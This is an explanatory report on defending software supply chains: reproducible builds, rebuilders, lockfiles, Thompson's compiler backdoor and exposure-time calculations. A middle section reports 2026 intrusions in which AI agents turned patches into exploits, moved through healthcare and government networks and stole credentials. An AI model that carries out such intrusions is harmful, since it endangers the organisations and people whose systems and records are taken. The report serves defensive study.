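# Reproducible builds and attested infrastructure as a defence against AI-accelerated intrusion

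## How software is built and installed, and where an intruder can enter

Defenders can use four practices to check that a computer runs the software its owners intended: reproducible builds, declared system configurations, software inventories with signed build records, and remote attestation. All four predate current AI systems, but they have drawn new interest because intruders now use AI agents to work faster than defenders respond. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out a task with little supervision.

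How software gets from its authors to a running machine determines what each of these practices can do. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) defines a software supply chain as the libraries, tools and infrastructure involved in developing, building and publishing a piece of software. The definition is recursive, because each library has its own supply chain, which is also part of the chain of any program that uses the library. Even a small program therefore has a long chain, most of it made by people the program's authors don't know.

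### From source code to a running server

For example, a tennis club's members might book courts through a small web service that two developers wrote in JavaScript. The source code is the text the developers typed, which other programmers can read. They keep it in a version control system such as Git, which stores every change with a name and a date. The build instructions are kept there too, and changing them can alter the finished program just as changing the source code can. Ladisa, Plate and colleagues point out in *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022) that plain Git does not make its users prove who they are. Hosting services such as GitHub add logins, permissions and reviews.

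The developers used packages that other people had published to handle dates, send e-mail and draw the calendar. A package used in a build this way is called a dependency. The developers list the ones they want in a short file. A package manager, usually npm for JavaScript, then works out which versions fit together, finds the further packages that those packages need, and downloads everything from a registry, a public service for sharing packages. npm has a registry of the same name, and Python developers use one called PyPI. The club's service has perhaps eight dependencies that its developers chose and dozens more that they have never heard of.

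A build turns source code and dependencies into something a computer can run, and a build pipeline is the automated service that does this and often publishes the result. *Build*, the terminology page of the industry specification Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), describes the usual order of events. A developer's change triggers the pipeline. The pipeline's control software reads the project's settings, fetches a first set of dependencies and starts a working environment. The project's own build steps then run inside that environment and may do almost anything, including downloading more files. The build produces one or more finished files.

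The artifact is the file that a team publishes and others install. SLSA uses the word more broadly, for any fixed piece of data, including source code. The tennis club's artifact is a container image, an archive that contains the service, all its dependencies and the parts of an operating system that they need. The pipeline uploads the image to a registry under a name, such as court-booking, and a version number.

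A registry is essentially a table that maps names to artifacts. In the model that SLSA uses, an artifact never changes, so publishing a new version of court-booking means pointing that name to a different file. A server that requests court-booking receives whichever file the name points to. Anyone who can change the mapping therefore controls what everybody installs, and a password or token that allows this can be as useful to an intruder as access to the source code.

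The last step is installation on the server, which downloads the image and starts it. By then, the developers have already installed the dependencies on their laptops, and the pipeline has installed them again for the build. Some packages contain install scripts, small programs that can run during installation, before anyone starts the service. npm used to run them automatically. Since version 12, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), it runs a dependency's script only if the developer has explicitly allowed it.

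The server then runs for months. It holds the database password and takes requests from anyone on the internet, and administrators occasionally change its settings by hand. After a while, nobody can be very confident that it still runs what the pipeline produced.

### Hashes, signatures and lockfiles

A cryptographic hash is a short value of fixed length computed from a file of any length, and the same file always gives the same value. With the hash function SHA-224, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" gives a value that begins 730e109b. Adding a full stop changes 111 of the 224 bits, and the value then begins 619cba8e. If a hash has L bits, finding a file that matches a given hash by brute force takes about 2^L attempts, which is infeasible at the common length of 256 bits. Finding any two files that share a hash takes only about 2^(L/2) attempts, which matters when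 one person prepares both files, a harmless one to show and a harmful one to swap in later. With a sound hash function, files with equal hashes can be treated as identical, but a hash doesn't show whether a file is safe.

A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and hands out a matching public key. If the calendar package's author signs version 2.1.0, anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if a single byte has changed since. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US federal standard by Chen, Moody and colleagues, gives the purposes of signatures as detecting unauthorised changes and authenticating the signer. But a thief who has copied the private key can produce signatures identical in appearance to the owner's, and a pipeline that is working correctly will put a valid signature on a program that an intruder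 altered before it was signed. The mathematics can also fail. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in December that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer post-quantum standards. They named no algorithms.

A lockfile is a file in which the package manager records exactly which packages a project uses. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a real project. The developers requested version ^11.1.0 of a package, meaning 11.1.0 or any later version below 12. npm selected 11.1.1 and recorded that version number, the file's address and its SHA-512 hash. On later installs, npm can fetch the same version and check it against the hash, even if 11.2.0 has since been released. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, the whole tree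 of packages is then identical.

The lockfile protects the club against a swapped file or an unnoticed upgrade. It does not help if the version that npm first locked was already malicious, because every later install will use that same version. A lockfile can also delay fixes. Gamage and colleagues report delayed updates among the difficulties that developers described in interviews.

### Four places of entry

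Ladisa and colleagues cover only malicious code, and sort more than a hundred attack routes, many of them by the stage at which the code gets in: the source, the build or the distribution. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) separates these deliberate attacks from accidental weaknesses, such as a vulnerable dependency that somebody exploits later. An intruder with the right password can also log in without using any of these routes, so the tennis club has four places of entry.

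| Place of entry | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious source code | Someone puts harmful code into the source of the service or of a dependency, so that every honest build contains it. | A volunteer adds a line to the calendar package that sends passwords to an outside address. |
| Tampered build or publication | The source is clean, but the artifact that people install is not what that source produces. | An intruder on the build machine swaps one file just before the build steps run. |
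| Unpatched flaw in honest software | A programmer made a mistake, nobody has repaired it on this machine, and the intruder exploits it. | An overlong name in a booking request lets a visitor run commands on the server. |
| Stolen credentials | The intruder uses someone's valid password, token or key and acts with that person's rights. | A thief copies an administrator's key from a laptop and logs in to the server. |

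Malicious source and a tampered build both put harmful code in the artifact. If an honest build of the published source would give the same artifact, the harm is in the source; otherwise, it counts as tampering. The difference also matters to attackers. Ladisa and colleagues note that malicious code in the source reaches everybody, including people who build the program themselves. Code that an intruder inserts during the build reaches only those who download the finished package, but it is usually harder to find, especially in compiled languages. A package whose name is one letter away from a popular one normally counts as malicious source, because its author wrote it to do harm and nobody altered it afterwards. An altered copy on the registry's own servers counts as tampering.

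An attacker can disguise malicious source code as a mistake. The working draft of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* includes the "bugdoor", a malicious change that looks benign to a reviewer, and offers no remedy for it. Once a bugdoor is running on the club's server, it works like any other unpatched flaw, and an update removes it in the same way.

The risk from an accidental flaw depends mainly on exposure time, the period when a working exploit exists and the machine is still unpatched. Suppose the club installs a repair ten days after its release. If attackers need a week to turn the published repair into an exploit, the server is exposed for three days. If they need an hour, it is exposed for nearly ten.

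Intruders often use stolen credentials to gain another entry. GitHub describes recent attacks as chains: the intruder takes over one project, collects credentials from the machines its code reaches, and uses them to publish more malware. In the worst case that SLSA considers, an install script obtains a signing key, which lets the intruder sign false records about other packages. Each step is a separate entry, so a defence should be credited only with the steps it stops.

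### Four practices, and what it means to close an entry

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source, environment and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical artifact. Independent parties called rebuilders can then build published software again and report whether their result matches the registry's copy.

A declared configuration is a text description from which a tool can generate a whole system. It replaces the changes that administrators would otherwise make by hand on each machine. If the club suspects its server, it can discard the machine and generate a new one from the text.

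A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Provenance is a signed record of which source and build pipeline produced an artifact. SLSA compares an SBOM to the ingredients label on food, and it compares its own rules, including those on provenance, to the handling standards and seals that make the label believable.

Remote attestation is a signed hardware report that lets a distant party check what software a machine has loaded. That party compares the hashes in the report with reference values, the known-good hashes for the software it expects.

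*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a first way to sort these practices by which of the four entries they close. It files the SBOM under transparency, because an organisation can use the list to find where it is exposed once a flaw becomes public. It files reproducible builds, signed provenance and pipeline attestation under build assurance, which concerns tampering. It is less clear whether any of these practices does much against malicious source code or stolen credentials.

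Safeguards can prevent an intrusion, detect it or help the defender recover from it. Prevention makes the intruder's step fail. Detection lets the step succeed but alerts the defender. Recovery removes the intruder and returns the machine to a known-good state. The obstacle to recovery is persistence, an intruder's ability to stay on a machine after a restart or a repair. The same check can prevent an intrusion or only detect it, depending on when it runs. If the server compares an image's hash with a trusted value before starting it, a swapped image never runs. If an auditor makes the comparison the next morning, the swapped image can run overnight. Recovery also cannot undo the theft of data, because replacing a server does not retrieve membership records that an intruder has copied. The safeguards that Ladisa and colleagues collected are mostly preventive or detective. They left out recovery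 because they were asking only how malicious code gets in.

An intruder's speed matters most for detection. If a rebuilder needs a day to report a mismatch and the club needs another day to act, that is soon enough to stop an intruder who takes a week to get from the web server to the membership database. It is much too late to stop one who takes an hour, although the club at least learns that it has something to clean up. A check that must succeed before installation does not depend on responding faster than the intruder, but it may delay updates. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, so that signs of malice have time to surface. Security fixes are exempt because delaying them would add to the exposure time.

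## Field reports of intrusions run with AI agents

For most of 2026, investigators described AI agents that carried out parts of an intrusion. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a program that went from a newly published patch to an attack without a person directing any step. Most public evidence comes from companies like Google that sell security services, and they mainly see attackers who make mistakes. Google's analysts, for example, found this program on a server that its operator had left open to the internet.

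### From a published patch to a working exploit

A patch changes the faulty lines of a program, so attackers who compare the code before and after can see roughly where the flaw was and try to exploit it on machines that still run the old version. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that a patch "only protects you once you've installed it".

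The program, called exploit_agent, makes this comparison continuously for popular web applications. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes it as a framework connected to several language models, some commercial and some run locally. When the models identify a likely flaw, the framework drafts an exploit and runs it. Two months earlier, Google had said it knew of no fully autonomous attack pipeline in use against real targets. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that this was the first attacker her team had identified who automated the whole sequence of finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to break in.

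There is good evidence that somebody built and ran the framework described in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), but weaker evidence of how well it worked. According to Markovic, a Russian comment in a settings file labelled the framework a "pilot", which suggests that the operator was still trying it out. Data stolen from victims was on the same server, but so were scripts for guessing passwords, so some of the thefts may have started with guessed passwords. Other traces suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

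A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists, and an n-day is one they exploit afterwards. Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to aim language models at n-days, because a patch leaves only a limited amount of code to examine. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that.

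Markovic reports that Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. This is only weak evidence about AI, because the count includes exploits of any origin and a single month is little basis for inferring a trend.

A better-documented case concerns PaperCut, an Australian company whose software manages office printers. In late August, attackers combined two flaws in its servers and exploited them as zero-days. Riley reports that researchers, including some at the security company Huntress, used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise tracked a campaign whose operators probably used language models to build their exploits. The campaign went on to hit hundreds of organisations. The one-day figure comes from defenders, so it shows how fast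 exploits can be built but not when the criminals had theirs.

Google's analysts complained of a flood of exploits written by language models "that are claimed to work but don't". Defenders lose time checking them. For an attacker with an automated system, a failed attempt uses little more than computing time.

The models themselves have improved at this work. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but could not establish a clear practical gain in finding them. For patching, the jump in exploitation is more worrying,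 because a published patch already reveals much of what an attacker needs to find the flaw. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

### Movement inside a network

Once inside, an intruder usually has to move from the first machine to the ones that hold something valuable. On 21 October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported on four attackers, whom it had traced between May and August, whose agents did this work. All four used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes a campaign against Argentine healthcare organisations in which one agent, the "Supervisor", picked the next task and another, the "Executor", carried it out.

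In one of these networks, firewalls or access controls blocked the agent's first attempt. It switched tactics 29 seconds later and targeted the domain controller, the server that manages logins for the whole network. After another 17 minutes it had five credential hashes, scrambled forms of passwords that an intruder can try to crack. The attacker compromised at least 15 organisations and took medical records from at least one.

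The 29 seconds are the time the agent took to recover from a failure. This differs from breakout time, the usual measure of speed at this stage, which runs from an intruder's first access to the move to another machine. CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* gave an average breakout time of 48 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2024 and a fastest case of 51 seconds, so breakouts in under a minute predate the 2026 agent campaigns. CrowdStrike is now moving away from breakout time, and Columbus found no agreement on what should replace it.

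In 2026, GreyNoise found that attackers in the PaperCut campaign had gone from one foothold to domain administrator, an account with control over the whole network, within minutes. In an interview for Nicole (2026), *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that attackers who used agents completed entire intrusions in minutes, and that the company had tracked 26 such attackers in 30 days.

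Larger operations can still take days. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed a nearly autonomous attack on government systems in July 2026. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the agents mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. A defender who responded within a day might have limited that theft, but in the Argentine network would have arrived long after the agent obtained the hashes.

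Some of the most striking numbers have little to do with AI. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates intrusions, reported that the median time between one group breaking in and handing access to a second group fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. *Attackers Went Agentic First*, an article about AI attackers by the security vendor Binary Defense, nevertheless attributes the fall to a change in business practice. The first group now installs the second group's malware in advance, so there is no sale to wait for.

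### More targets through the same entrances

One intruder can now attack many organisations at once. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from Google's September report in which a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and ran a group of agents from there. The criminal planned, built and carried out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours, using a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions.

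This also takes little engineering. Two of CrowdStrike's four attackers used elaborate harnesses, the software that connects a language model to outside tools, and two used simple ones. Geller (2026) reports in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* that the two with simple harnesses still broke into numerous organisations. CrowdStrike concluded that the main limit on the size of a campaign is the attacker's token budget, meaning how much text the attacker can pay a model to process. Costello expects the change to matter most for small criminal groups, who can now do work that used to need a specialist. He thinks state-backed groups still have an advantage in long, carefully targeted operations.

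Instead of writing their own harness, many attackers use open-source frameworks made for penetration testing, in which a company has someone attack its systems to find weaknesses. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used the best known of these, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign against several high-value targets in which the attackers combined ARTEX with the Chinese model DeepSeek and a second commercial model. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes another campaign, in which the intruders stole data from financial institutions. According to Riley, a third group scanned a wide range of organisations in Asia from late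 August to early October with a modified version of PentAGI, a similar framework.

The ways attackers get in have changed much less. Google's analysts wrote that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", and gave compromised credentials and unpatched systems as examples, which are two of the four places of entry. Worms that spread through package registries also use malicious source code and tampered publication. The intrusions described here give little reason to think that AI has created a fifth place of entry. A company that had installed patches and protected its passwords would have been a harder target for most of these attackers, however fast they worked.

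The agents are also noisy. Google says current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". They try many things quickly and leave traffic and traces of code that defenders can recognise. Google expects later versions to be stealthier. Even now, defenders benefit from this noise only if they act on it in time. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer organisation that warns owners of vulnerable systems, has given its own timings for an intrusion: 19 minutes to detect it, 19 hours to the first response and nine more hours to contain it. An agent as fast as the one in Argentina could have obtained credential hashes before detection and then had more than a day to use them before containment.

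### Calculating exposure time

For an unpatched flaw, the defender's delay and the attacker's speed can go into one sum. All times run from the release of the patch:

exposure time = max(0, time to find affected machines + time to build the fix + time to deploy it − time to exploit)

The time to find affected machines is how long an organisation takes to learn which of its computers contain the flawed component. Building the fix means producing a new version of the organisation's own software or disk image with the patched component. It excludes the original author's work on the patch, which is already finished. Deployment is the time needed to install the new version everywhere. The function max(0, …) sets the result to zero if the organisation finishes before a working exploit exists.

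Suppose a company runs several hundred servers. It needs 72 hours to find the affected ones, six to build the fix and 48 to deploy it, and attackers have an exploit ten hours after the patch:

72 + 6 + 48 − 10 = 116 hours

In this illustrative example, the company needs 126 hours in all. If attackers took ten days to write the exploit, as a skilled person working by hand might, the company would finish with more than four days to spare. If they take ten hours, it is exposed for 116 hours, or almost five days. If they take one hour, the exposure rises to 125 hours, an increase of about 8 per cent. The drop from days to hours therefore matters more than any later speed-up. Once attackers need only ten hours, nearly all of the exposure comes from the company's own delays, and faster attackers can add at most ten hours to it as long as they start from the patch.

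They may not need the patch. When attackers exploit a flaw before its patch exists, the time to exploit is negative, and subtracting a negative number adds to the total. If they began five days before the patch, the last term is −120 hours:

72 + 6 + 48 − (−120) = 246 hours

A company that could find, build and deploy instantly would still have been exposed for 120 hours. Faster patching shortens this kind of exposure but can't remove the part that came before the patch.

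The sum is for tasks done one after another. If the company builds the fix while it is still searching for affected machines, it saves the six hours, and the exposure falls to 110 hours. The result also applies only to the last server updated. If the company updates its servers at a steady rate over the 48 hours, the average server is exposed for 92 hours. A company can sometimes protect itself before the fix is in place, for example by disconnecting the vulnerable service.

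A server may spend 116 hours exposed without anyone trying the exploit on it. Agents that are cheap to run make this less likely, because an attacker who can try every reachable server has less reason to choose among them. The formula also leaves out stolen credentials, which work just as well on a fully patched server.

### What "time to exploit" measures

The last term is the hardest to estimate. Published averages for time to exploit range from several weeks to less than zero, and much of the spread comes from how people measure it. They may start counting when a flaw becomes public or when the patch comes out, and stop at the first working exploit, the first known attack or the first large campaign.

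The PaperCut flaws show how much this matters. The table applies the different stopping points to the company that needs 126 hours to update, assuming the patch came out on the day of disclosure.

| Event that stops the clock | Time after disclosure | Company's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| First known attack | Negative, because attackers used the flaws as zero-days | More than 126 hours |
| Researchers' first working exploits | Within 24 hours | At least 102 hours |
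| Mass campaign tracked by GreyNoise | About 96 hours | About 30 hours |

All three rows describe the same flaws. An organisation that expects spies to target it should use the first row, because a few skilled attackers may have the exploit early. The third row is closer to the real danger for an ordinary company that only mass campaigns are likely to reach, but it leaves no safety margin.

Averages over many flaws can also mislead. Mandiant's *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) examined flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers were known to have exploited, and gave an average time to exploit of five days, down from 32 days in 2021 and 2022. That average excluded 15 outliers, and with them included it was 47 days. Both averages are correct, but they give very different impressions of how long there is to patch.

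A negative mean is just as easy to misread. If attackers exploit one flaw 20 days before its patch and another six days after, the mean is minus seven days. That figure matches neither case and obscures the six days defenders had to apply the second patch. Zero-days and n-days need separate figures because fast patching can prevent exposure only to n-days.

The samples are also biased. Studies of time to exploit usually cover only flaws whose exploitation was detected, so they can't show how likely an average flaw is to be exploited. When early attacks go undetected, the recorded times are too long. Averages for recent years are too short, because a flaw disclosed last month can't yet have a time to exploit of six months. Those averages will rise as later cases are added, so part of any apparent acceleration may come from this effect.

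Security vendors produce many of these figures and have a commercial interest in short ones, although they also have the best view of real intrusions. The PaperCut case, which doesn't depend on an average, supports a planning figure of a day or less for a flaw that attracts attention. Ten hours is therefore a reasonable value for the illustration, but it isn't a measured average. A cautious defender would plan for the fastest attackers likely to take an interest, since one early exploit is enough for an intrusion.

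## What a matching independent rebuild proves

Fast patching does not protect against an artifact that an intruder altered before anyone installed it, and the artifact may still carry a valid signature. An outsider can catch the change by rebuilding the artifact from the same source and comparing the two results.

### Reproducible, hermetic and verifiable builds

The Reproducible Builds project promotes this kind of checking. Under its *Definitions*, the software's authors or distributors specify which files must match bit for bit and which features of the build environment matter, such as tool versions and language settings. They usually exclude by-products such as build logs.

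A hermetic build can use only inputs that its developers declared in advance. Verifiability concerns what outsiders can find out. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, call an artifact verifiable if someone who starts with only the published file can recover enough about its source and build to make an equivalent copy. The tennis club's build could have any one of these properties without the other two:

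| Property | A build that has only this property |
|---|---|
| Reproducible | The build downloads a map of the courts from a website. The map never changes, so the output is always the same. Nothing in the image or the registry shows which version of the source the developers used. |
| Hermetic | The build has no network access and uses only declared files. Several processor cores share the work, and the output lists their results in whatever order they finish. Again, outsiders can't tell which source to use. |
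| Verifiable | The image comes with its exact source version, tools and commands. The build downloads the map and also writes the current time into the program, so every copy is slightly different. |

Packages are harder to verify on some registries than on others. Debian, a volunteer-maintained version of the Linux operating system, builds packages on its own machines and records what went into them. npm and PyPI accept finished files that developers built elsewhere, so neither registry has an authoritative record of how they were made. An npm package can therefore be reproducible in principle even when nobody outside the project has the information to reproduce it.

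### Why honest builds differ

Two untampered builds of the same source often produce different files. Many tools write the current date into their output. Some record the directory where the build ran, so a build in /home/anna differs from one in /home/ben. If a tool packs files in the order the disk lists them, two computers can produce archives with the same files in a different order. A newer version of a tool may also translate the same source differently. Solarin and colleagues cite the Python package tidesurf, whose developers used version 3.2.3 of the tool Cython. The rebuild used version 3.2.6 and generated different C code.

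Developers can remove most of these differences. They can build in a fixed directory, sort files before packing them and record exact tool versions. For dates, they can set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a variable that holds a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. A build with the value 1796083200 is dated midnight on 1 December 2026 (UTC), whenever it runs. Developers normally choose the date of the last change to the source. The variable works only with tools that support it.

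Solarin and colleagues identified 185 causes of mismatches in 134 packages. Differences in tool or dependency versions accounted for 47 and unfixed timestamps for only 18. Their rebuilds set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which may partly explain why timestamps caused so few mismatches.

Some programs differ between builds on purpose. In its April report, Reproducible Builds (2026) described programs written in Rust that include random bytes chosen during the build. The bytes are a secret that makes it harder for an attacker to slow the program down with specially chosen input. But the developer kpcyrd pointed out that most users download the same compiled file, so an attacker can download it too and read the secret.

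Developers investigate a mismatch with diffoscope, a program that unpacks two artifacts, including any archives inside them, and displays the differences in readable form. A person still has to work out what caused the differences. Two members of Solarin's team spent 30 to 60 minutes on each package they examined this way. One small change to a Python package can produce several differences, because the package contains a list of its own files' hashes.

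### From matching hashes to an honest build

Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, express the idea behind rebuilding as a formula:

source₁ = source₂ ⇒ build₁(source₁) = build₂(source₂)

In words, two builds of the same source should give the same package. For the tennis club, the argument runs as follows:

1. A rebuilder obtains the source of court-booking version 3 and builds it on its own machines.
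2. The result has the same hash as the registry's copy, so the two files are identical.
3. If an intruder had altered the registry's copy, it would differ from an honest build of that source.
4. Therefore, either nobody altered the registry's copy, or somebody altered the rebuilder's result in exactly the same way.

No single builder, acting alone, can have changed the artifact without causing a mismatch. That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

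- **The rebuilder used the right source.** Dietrich and White describe a rebuild of version 1.5.2 of the Python package freezegun. Its provenance named the saved state of the source that had started the release process, but a later step in that process changed the version number. The rebuild therefore produced version 1.5.1. The rebuild tool's developers have since fixed this problem.
- **The build instructions are honest.** If an intruder has added a harmful step to them, everyone who follows them gets the same harmful artifact. Solarin and colleagues reduce this risk by using each registry's standard build commands instead of repeating the project's own release process.
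- **The dependencies are honest.** Most builds use files that somebody else has already built. Reproducible Builds' *Formal definition* notes that a full check must therefore repeat the process for every one of those files, back to their sources.
- **The rebuilder really did the work.** A lazy or dishonest one could copy the hash from the registry.
- **The builders are separate.** The same intruder must not control both, and they must not share a tool that an intruder has altered.
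- **The hash function is sound.**
- **The user installs the file that the rebuilder checked.** The rebuilder's report must also reach the user unaltered.

A match is much more informative than a mismatch. A mismatch can come from a harmless timestamp or from an attack, and the hashes alone don't show which (Méndez Veiga and Hänggi, *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing*, 2025). A mismatch is more alarming if earlier versions of the same package have always matched.

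### The compiler that every rebuilder shares

Suppose that an intruder wants to get an altered image past three rebuilders, and has a 0.05 chance of controlling each of them. If these chances are independent, the probability of controlling all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or one in 8,000. But the rebuilders may all use the same compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. If there is a 0.01 chance that the intruder has altered the compiler, the probability of success becomes

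0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101

That is about 80 times as high. Extra rebuilders hardly help. With ten, the chance that an attacker separately controls them all is about one in ten trillion, but the total risk is still 0.01. Requiring identical bytes makes this problem worse, because rebuilders usually need exactly the same compiler version to produce them.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, explains how such a compiler could work. When the altered compiler compiles the Unix login program, it adds a backdoor. When it compiles the compiler's own source, it inserts the code for both alterations into the new compiler. An intruder can then delete every trace from the source, because the compiled file will pass the alterations on to each new version. Anyone who reads the source of either program finds nothing wrong, and the rebuilders all get the same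 altered result.

David A. Wheeler's answer, which he published in 2005, is diverse double-compiling. It tests a suspect compiler, A, with the help of an unrelated compiler, T:

1. Compile A's source with T. The resulting compiler, A₁, consists of different instructions from A because T translates differently, but it should behave as A's source specifies.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with A₁, to get A₂.
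3. Compare A₂ with A.

If A is an honest build of its own source, made with an earlier copy of itself, A₂ and A should be identical. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, they will differ unless T adds the same backdoor. T can have other faults. The test requires A to give the same output every time, so it depends on reproducible builds. If T has an independent 0.01 chance of containing a matching backdoor, the chance that the compiler is altered and still passes the test is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The intruder's total chance of getting past the three rebuilders then falls from 0.0101 to about 0.0002.

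An unrelated compiler can be hard to find. In February, Reproducible Builds (2026) reported on Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis, which proposes using the shell, the program that runs typed commands on Unix-like systems. Huberdeau's C compiler, pnut, can start from readable source on any shell that follows the POSIX standard. Different programmers have written many such shells, so an intruder would have to alter several of them in matching ways.

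Bootstrappable builds avoid the inherited compiler file. The builder starts with a program small enough for a person to inspect, uses it to build a slightly more capable tool, and so on up to a modern compiler. This leaves an intruder no large compiled file in which to hide Thompson's backdoor. Since 2022, the Linux distribution GNU Guix has been able to start from a program of 357 bytes. The chain is long, partly because old tools can't compile new ones. The small C compiler TCC, for example, can compile GCC only up to version 4.7, so that version has to compile later ones. The builder still has to trust the source of every tool in the chain, as well as the processor and operating system on which it starts.

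Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus have proposed running the compiler in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a mathematical proof that a particular compiler turned particular source code into a particular file. Users can check the proof instead of relying on rebuilders. But the output of a compiler with Thompson's backdoor would also come with a valid proof, so users would still need Wheeler's test or a bootstrapped compiler.

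### Publishing the results and acting on them

Méndez Veiga and Hänggi explain that reproducible builds protect users only if independent rebuilders compare their results with the published files, and package managers or app stores then warn users or block files that don't match. In 2025 they knew of no package manager or app store that used such results, although experimental add-ons already existed.

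The repro-threshold tool, which kpcyrd (2025) announced in *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*, works with APT, Debian's package manager. The user chooses some rebuilders and decides how many of them must confirm a package. When the user installs a package, the tool requests signed statements about it from the rebuilders and checks whether enough of them confirm it. According to Docs.rs' *repro-threshold 0.1.0*, users have to trust that no group of rebuilders large enough to meet the threshold will collude.

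An intruder who controls a rebuilder can confirm an altered package or refuse to confirm a genuine one. A higher threshold makes the first attack harder but the second easier. If the second attack blocked a security fix, it would add to the exposure time. The table assumes three independent rebuilders, each with a 0.05 chance of being under the intruder's control, and leaves out the shared compiler.

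| Confirmations required | Chance that the intruder can get an altered package accepted | Chance that the intruder can block a genuine one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.143 | 0.000125 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.00725 | 0.00725 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.000125 | 0.143 |

For most users, requiring two out of three rebuilders to confirm a build is probably a sensible compromise. A requirement for all three would also fail whenever one was offline.

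The tool's documentation calls it "very experimental". Users can't yet run a whole Debian system on reproducible packages alone, so the tool lets them exempt packages by adding them to a "blindly trust" list. An intruder who can alter an exempt package doesn't have to get past the rebuilders. kpcyrd gives the Linux kernel, which controls everything else on the machine, as one example of a package that might need to be exempted.

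Debian now blocks some unreproducible packages before most users can install them. *Bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that Debian's software would keep new packages out of "testing", the collection that becomes the next stable release, if nobody could reproduce them. The software also blocks updates to existing packages that have stopped being reproducible. Gevers (2026), who made the announcement, added in a follow-up message that developers could request exceptions.

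A rebuild prevents an intrusion only if the package manager waits for the result, and some delay is hard to avoid. In March, Reproducible Builds (2026) announced a version of rebuilderd, the server software behind Debian's public rebuilding service, that can postpone its first rebuild to give the package archive time to update.

### Weaker standards of equality

Strict comparison produces many false alarms. In Dietrich and White's tests, fewer than one in five rebuilt Python packages matched bit for bit, and they warn that engineers who see mostly harmless alerts start to ignore them. A looser standard can reduce alerts, but an intruder may be able to hide a change in whatever the standard ignores. Solarin and colleagues distinguish four levels, and the last column gives examples of this risk.

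| Level | What the comparison ignores | What an intruder might get through |
|---|---|---|
| L1: identical bytes | Nothing | No change to the artifact, if the assumptions above hold |
| L2: same contents | Dates, file order, compression, ownership and permissions in the archive | A permission that lets any user overwrite a program |
| L3: same code | Also documentation, generated descriptions and some lockfiles | An extra dependency, if the check ignores the part of the description that lists them |
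| L4: same behaviour | Any difference that an analysis finds harmless | Anything that the analysis misses |

L3 needs particular care because a file that looks like a description can still affect what the computer does. A Python package's METADATA file lists its dependencies. If the comparison ignored that whole file, an intruder could add a malicious package to the list without touching the program's code. Solarin and colleagues also allow differences in generated files called _version.py, which contain Python code that may run. They treat an L3 match as evidence that the package came from its source, but say it doesn't prove the ignored differences are harmless. They left L4 out of their tests because the necessary analysis may be unavailable or wrong.

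Dietrich and White's tool, daleq4py, is more selective. It converts the dependency list to a standard form before comparing it, so an added dependency would still cause a mismatch. It ignores comments and formatting in Python files, and it records every rule it applies. The rules are supposed to remove only information that can't affect behaviour. People checked this by reading the rules, but there is no machine-checked proof.

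Checking only the readable source files would not be enough. Ohm, Pohl and colleagues, whose work Reproducible Builds summarised in March, showed that an attacker can put malicious instructions into Python's cache files, which hold code that Python has already translated. This leaves the readable source unchanged, and Python's own integrity checks don't detect it.

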